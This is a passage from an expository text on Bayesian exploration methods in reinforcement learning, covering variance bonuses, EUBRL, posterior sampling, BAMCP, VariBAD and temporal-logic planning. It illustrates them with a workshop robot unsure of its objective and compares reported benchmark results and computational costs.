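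In the earlier example, a sorted tray earned a payment with probability 0.8 or 0.3, depending on the job. When the jobs are equally likely, the standard deviation of that probability is 0.25. It drops to 0.22 after one payment and 0.16 after two, for every tray the robot could sort. If the robot knows that all twenty drawers have the same wiring and that their buttons either always work or never do, one press removes the bonus for all of them. A bonus based on separate counts would still reward it for pressing the other nineteen.

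Sorg and colleagues tested the variance bonus in a game called *Hunt the Wumpus*. A monster hides in a cave of 16 squares, and each square may contain a pit. The agent can smell the monster or feel a breeze from a pit only when it is next to one, and it has a single arrow. It gets 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 for any other step. Since the agent has only one life, it needs to find the monster without exploring so much that it falls into a pit. The agent averaged 0.508 per game with the variance bonus, compared with 0.293 with Kolter and Ng's bonus and 0.266 when it planned on the average world without a bonus. With the variance bonus, it sometimes wasted time locating more pits after it had found the monster, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether that knowledge is still useful.

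The five-state chain shows how much the prior matters. In the table, the first column of scores is for agents that were given everything about the chain except one slip probability, shared by all states and actions. The second is for agents with a separate Dirichlet prior for each action in each state. Scores are total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, and the best policy scores 3,677.

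| Planning method | One unknown slip probability | Separate priors |
|---|---|---|
| Average world, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,078 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/n$ | 3,645 | 3,430 |
| Bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3,645 | 3,462 |
| Variance bonus | 3,645 | 3,465 |

The standard errors are between 20 and 50, so the three bonuses perform about equally well here. Knowing the structure of the problem helped more than any bonus, since the simplest planner with the better prior outperformed every planner without it.

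*EUBRL*, published by Ma and Lee in December 2025, changes how the bonus combines with the reward. Adding a bonus to a reward estimate still gives the estimate full weight, even if the agent has almost no evidence for it. Their method mixes the two instead:

$$\left(1 - P_U\right)\bar{r} + P_U\, \mathcal{E}, \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the agent's uncertainty about the action, and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is the maximum possible uncertainty. At maximum uncertainty, the agent ignores its reward estimate. At half the maximum, the estimate has half its full weight, so an error of 0.2 in the estimate changes the planning reward by 0.1.

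On the five-state chain, this method scored 3,473, statistically indistinguishable from the variance bonus's score. Its advantage was clearer on harder problems. In DeepSea, an agent has to move right at every step to reach a treasure, and each move right carries a small penalty. On a 20 × 20 grid, random moves would succeed about once in a million attempts. In a version with random failures and misleading rewards, the new method with an exploratory prior solved the task in all 20 runs at every size tested, which Ma and Lee say no earlier method had done. They also tested a chain on which the agent can stay still without penalty or walk to either end. If each end is ten steps away, the reward at the left end only cancels the penalties for walking there, while the right end leaves a net gain of 10. The method again learned faster and succeeded more often than the other methods, including when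 actions often had the opposite effect.

All these problems have few enough states to use a table of counts. Ma and Lee leave efficient planning with neural networks as an open problem.

### Acting on one sampled world

*Posterior sampling* plans for one possible world at a time instead of averaging over them. The robot draws a complete world at random from its posterior, finds the best policy for that world, and follows it for an episode. It then updates its belief and draws again. If it gives sorting a probability of 0.73, it spends 73% of episodes acting as if its job were sorting. As its belief becomes more certain, it draws unlikely worlds less often and explores less. Each episode requires solving only one ordinary MDP, and there is no exploration bonus to tune.

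*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that posterior sampling does not attempt to be Bayes-optimal. Its weakness is clearest when an action is useful only for the information it provides. Suppose the robot is equally unsure between two jobs, doing the right one earns 1, and asking the owner first reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5. But with posterior sampling, the robot plans as if the world it drew were the true one. The right job is already settled in that world, so asking would only reduce the reward, and the robot never asks. A large enough variance bonus would lead it to ask, since it doesn't know which answer it will hear.

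In *EUBRL*, posterior sampling scored 3,158 on the five-state chain, only slightly above planning on the average world with no bonus. It also became less reliable in DeepSea as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suggest that posterior sampling draws new worlds too often, so the agent keeps changing its plan when it has almost found the best one.

### Searching through sampled futures

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, by Guez, Silver and Dayan, stays closer to the full problem. Their method, BAMCP, builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each real action, it repeats the following steps until it runs out of time:

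1. Draw one world from the current posterior.
2. Follow the tree from the present situation, choosing actions that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried, and use the drawn world to decide their results.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and play on with a simple policy to estimate what it is worth.
4. Update the average return of every action taken along the way.

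In the second step, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s,h)}{N(s,h,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the action's average return so far, $N(s,h)$ is the number of simulations that have reached this point, $N(s,h,a)$ is how many of them took this action, and $c$ is a constant.

The search accounts for future learning without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose again that the drawer's button works with probability 0.9 if the job is sorting and 0.5 if it is clearing the bench, with the jobs equally likely. Of 1,000 simulated presses, about 500 use a sorting world, where 450 open the drawer, and the other 500 use a bench-clearing world, where 250 do. Among the simulations that continue from an open drawer, 450 out of 700, or 64%, use a sorting world, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule would give. The agent can also sample only the action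 effects that come up in each simulation, instead of a whole world. In a maze with 264 states, this made the search 35 times faster.

Guez and colleagues gave each method a similar limit on planning time and ran it with its best settings. The table compares the total reward of BAMCP and Kolter and Ng's bonus method.

| Problem | States | Planning time per step | BAMCP | Average world with bonus |
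|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops | 9 | 0.25 s | 387.6 | 386 |
| Small grid | 25 | 1 s | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| Larger grid | 100 | 1 s | 32.7 | 10 |
| Maze | 264 | 1.5 s | 965.2 | 184.6 |

The bonus method, which takes less computation, was almost as good as BAMCP on the smallest problem but far behind on the largest. BAMCP also improved with extra planning time, while the bonus method could not. However, the maze test lasted 20,000 steps, so a run that used the full time limit at every step would have spent over eight hours planning.

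Methods that solve a whole world at once could not run on the infinite grid with unknown row and column parameters. BAMCP only had to update its belief once per real step, and it collected more reward when it had more time to plan. It did worse with the row and column priors swapped. This test is unusually relevant to an agent with an unknown objective, because BAMCP had to learn where the rewards were.

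With unlimited simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. It can take a long time to choose correctly between nearly equal actions, such as the lever with an index of 0.5044 and the guaranteed payment of 0.5. A mistake there matters little, since taking the guaranteed payment once before trying the lever would lose at most 0.0044 from a total of about 10. A more serious problem arises when the best plan starts with actions that look bad at first, because the search can then leave that plan underexplored for a very long time.

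### Paying for the planning in advance

A designer can avoid searching before every action by training a neural network on many tasks so that it responds to evidence as a Bayesian planner would. In VariBAD, a 2021 method by Zintgraf and colleagues, one network summarises the agent's history as an approximate belief about the current task, and is trained so that the summary helps predict states and rewards. A second network chooses actions using the summary and the present state. After training, each decision needs only a quick calculation.

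The training tasks act as the prior, so the agent may respond badly to a task unlike any of them. Training can also take a lot of computation, because the agent has to learn how to explore as well as how to do each task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains that this training is worthwhile when a designer expects many similar tasks and training a new agent from scratch for each would take too long.

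*VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, February 2026) combined a learned belief with planning. The agent simulates several copies of its current situation, called particles. For each particle, it samples an action, predicts the reward and next state, and updates that particle's belief. It then duplicates particles with good prospects and drops those with poor ones. The agent chooses from the first actions of the surviving particles, and its network learns to make similar choices with less planning. An earlier extension of VariBAD also planned ahead but kept the belief fixed as it did.

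De Vries and colleagues chose a network that suits long histories because it can combine steps in parallel during training. Its training time rises only with the logarithm of the history's length, whereas a standard recurrent network has to process the steps one after another, so its training time rises in proportion to the length. They ran their experiments on data-centre graphics cards, but most of the agents also trained in a few hours on a single consumer card, an RTX 4080.

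In a small grid world, the agent had six episodes of ten steps to find a hidden goal and return to it. It learned better when it planned four steps ahead with 32 particles than when it planned one step ahead with eight, but this required 16 times as many simulated steps per decision. On another task, in which the agent had 20 attempts to find the highest value of an unknown function, more particles slightly reduced performance. The researchers suspect that using fewer particles added useful randomness. RL², a comparison method that doesn't plan, failed to learn either task, possibly because it was poorly tuned. The experiments therefore don't show how much the new method improves on a well-tuned alternative.

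### When trials are the main expense

Faster computers don't make a real drawer open faster. *EUBRL* gives a known lower limit on how many steps an agent can need before it reliably performs within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number in the hardest worlds is at least

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

In the workshop with 1,000 states, ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the return is at most 20. Getting within 1 of the best policy's return could take about 80 million steps, which is two and a half years at one step per second. No planning method can avoid this if the agent must be ready for every possible world of that size.

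Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Sorg and colleagues point out that if the robot knows each action always has the same result in a given state, it only needs to try each action once in each state, which is at most 10,000 tries. In *EUBRL*, agents that assumed movement worked the same way everywhere learned faster than agents that studied each state separately.

A wrong prior can cancel these savings. Ma and Lee prove that an agent with a confident, mistaken prior may keep choosing a bad action indefinitely. Kolter and Ng found that a weak prior made little difference in their chain, but a strong, misleading one hurt performance.

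More planning can also reduce the number of trials, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, September 2026). A designer states the objective as a logical formula, such as "visit A, then B, then C" or "visit A and B again and again". The method turns the formula into an *automaton*, a small diagram that tracks which parts of the task the agent has completed. It then runs a version of BAMCP that includes this progress in every simulated future and ends a simulation early if the task has become impossible.

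On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the new agent learned to visit three places in order after 75 episodes and then succeeded 99.8% of the time. A similar agent that kept no model of the world needed 125 episodes to reach 99.5%. Standard BAMCP, which doesn't track progress through the formula, succeeded only 7.8% of the time after 75 episodes. Without its potential-based bonus, the new agent needed 175 episodes. These episode counts leave out the extra computation for the tree search, so the method is most attractive where trials are slow or risky. In a task with a forbidden area, letting the agent use its model to reject actions that seemed too dangerous reduced violations during the first 40 training episodes from 21.5 to 18.7.

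Hau and Abate's agent knows its objective from the start and only has to learn the effects of its actions. A robot that isn't told its objective would also need candidate formulas, a probability for each, and evidence that distinguishes them.

### The bonus returns

A Bayesian agent in principle needs no separate drive to explore, but full planning takes too much computation, so Kolter and Ng, Sorg and colleagues, and Ma and Lee all add a reward for uncertainty or unfamiliarity. This supports Lidayan and colleagues' view that intrinsic rewards compensate for undervalued information. It also lets supporters of intrinsic motivation reasonably reply that a working Bayesian robot may look much like a curious one.

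Here, by contrast, the bonus depends on the belief and competes with an estimated reward, but the designer still has to set its strength. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Kolter and Ng's method needed a different bonus strength $\beta$ for each problem to perform best. In setting $\beta$, the designer chooses by hand how much reward information is worth, which full Bayesian planning would have calculated.

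A bonus can also lead the robot away from the policy it is supposed to approximate. Recall the two identical chutes, only one of which leads to the owner. The reward for either chute has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which never falls because the robot gets no feedback. Suppose the robot could also put trays on a shelf for a guaranteed reward of 0.7. The Bayes-optimal robot uses the shelf, but with a variance bonus of strength 1, each chute appears to be worth $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the robot uses the chutes forever and averages 0.5. Sorg and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires uncertainty to shrink with experience. A bonus for expected information gain would be zero here, since the robot expects to learn nothing from either chute.

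If the prior gives every reward function the same probability as its opposite, the bonus is the only influence on the robot's choice of actions. A Bayes-optimal robot that expects no evidence about the reward is then indifferent between its actions. A robot with a bonus will explore energetically, but because of the approximation rather than its beliefs about the job.

### Is empowerment cheaper?

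Empowerment avoids the growth in beliefs because it depends only on the physical state and the effects of actions. But calculating it exactly still takes exponentially more work as the number of steps increases, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to include every sequence of actions. In the world with five states and two actions, there are about a million 20-step sequences from each state, or five million altogether. That number is easily manageable, unlike the roughly $10^{17}$ records that a full Bayesian plan might have to cover.

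Approximate planning, by contrast, takes less computation than empowerment. On the average model of the same world, one pass takes 50 multiplications, so 200 passes take 10,000. Adding a bonus changes this little. A designer who chooses empowerment only to save computation should therefore compare it with this kind of planner, although the two calculate different things. A robot that maximises empowerment must also plan a route to the states where empowerment is high.

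Learned estimates avoid listing every sequence but need a lot of training. Ji and colleagues' skill-based agent took a billion steps to learn in Crafter, a much richer world than the small grid in which de Vries and colleagues tested their planner. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant shows that planning with beliefs about a goal can also work at scale. These systems solved different problems, so their training requirements do not show which approach generally needs less computation.

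Both approaches also have to learn what actions do. In an unfamiliar workshop, an empowerment agent and a Bayesian agent both need trials to discover which buttons work. The empowerment agent can skip the trials that would reveal what the owner wants, but only because it never uses that information.
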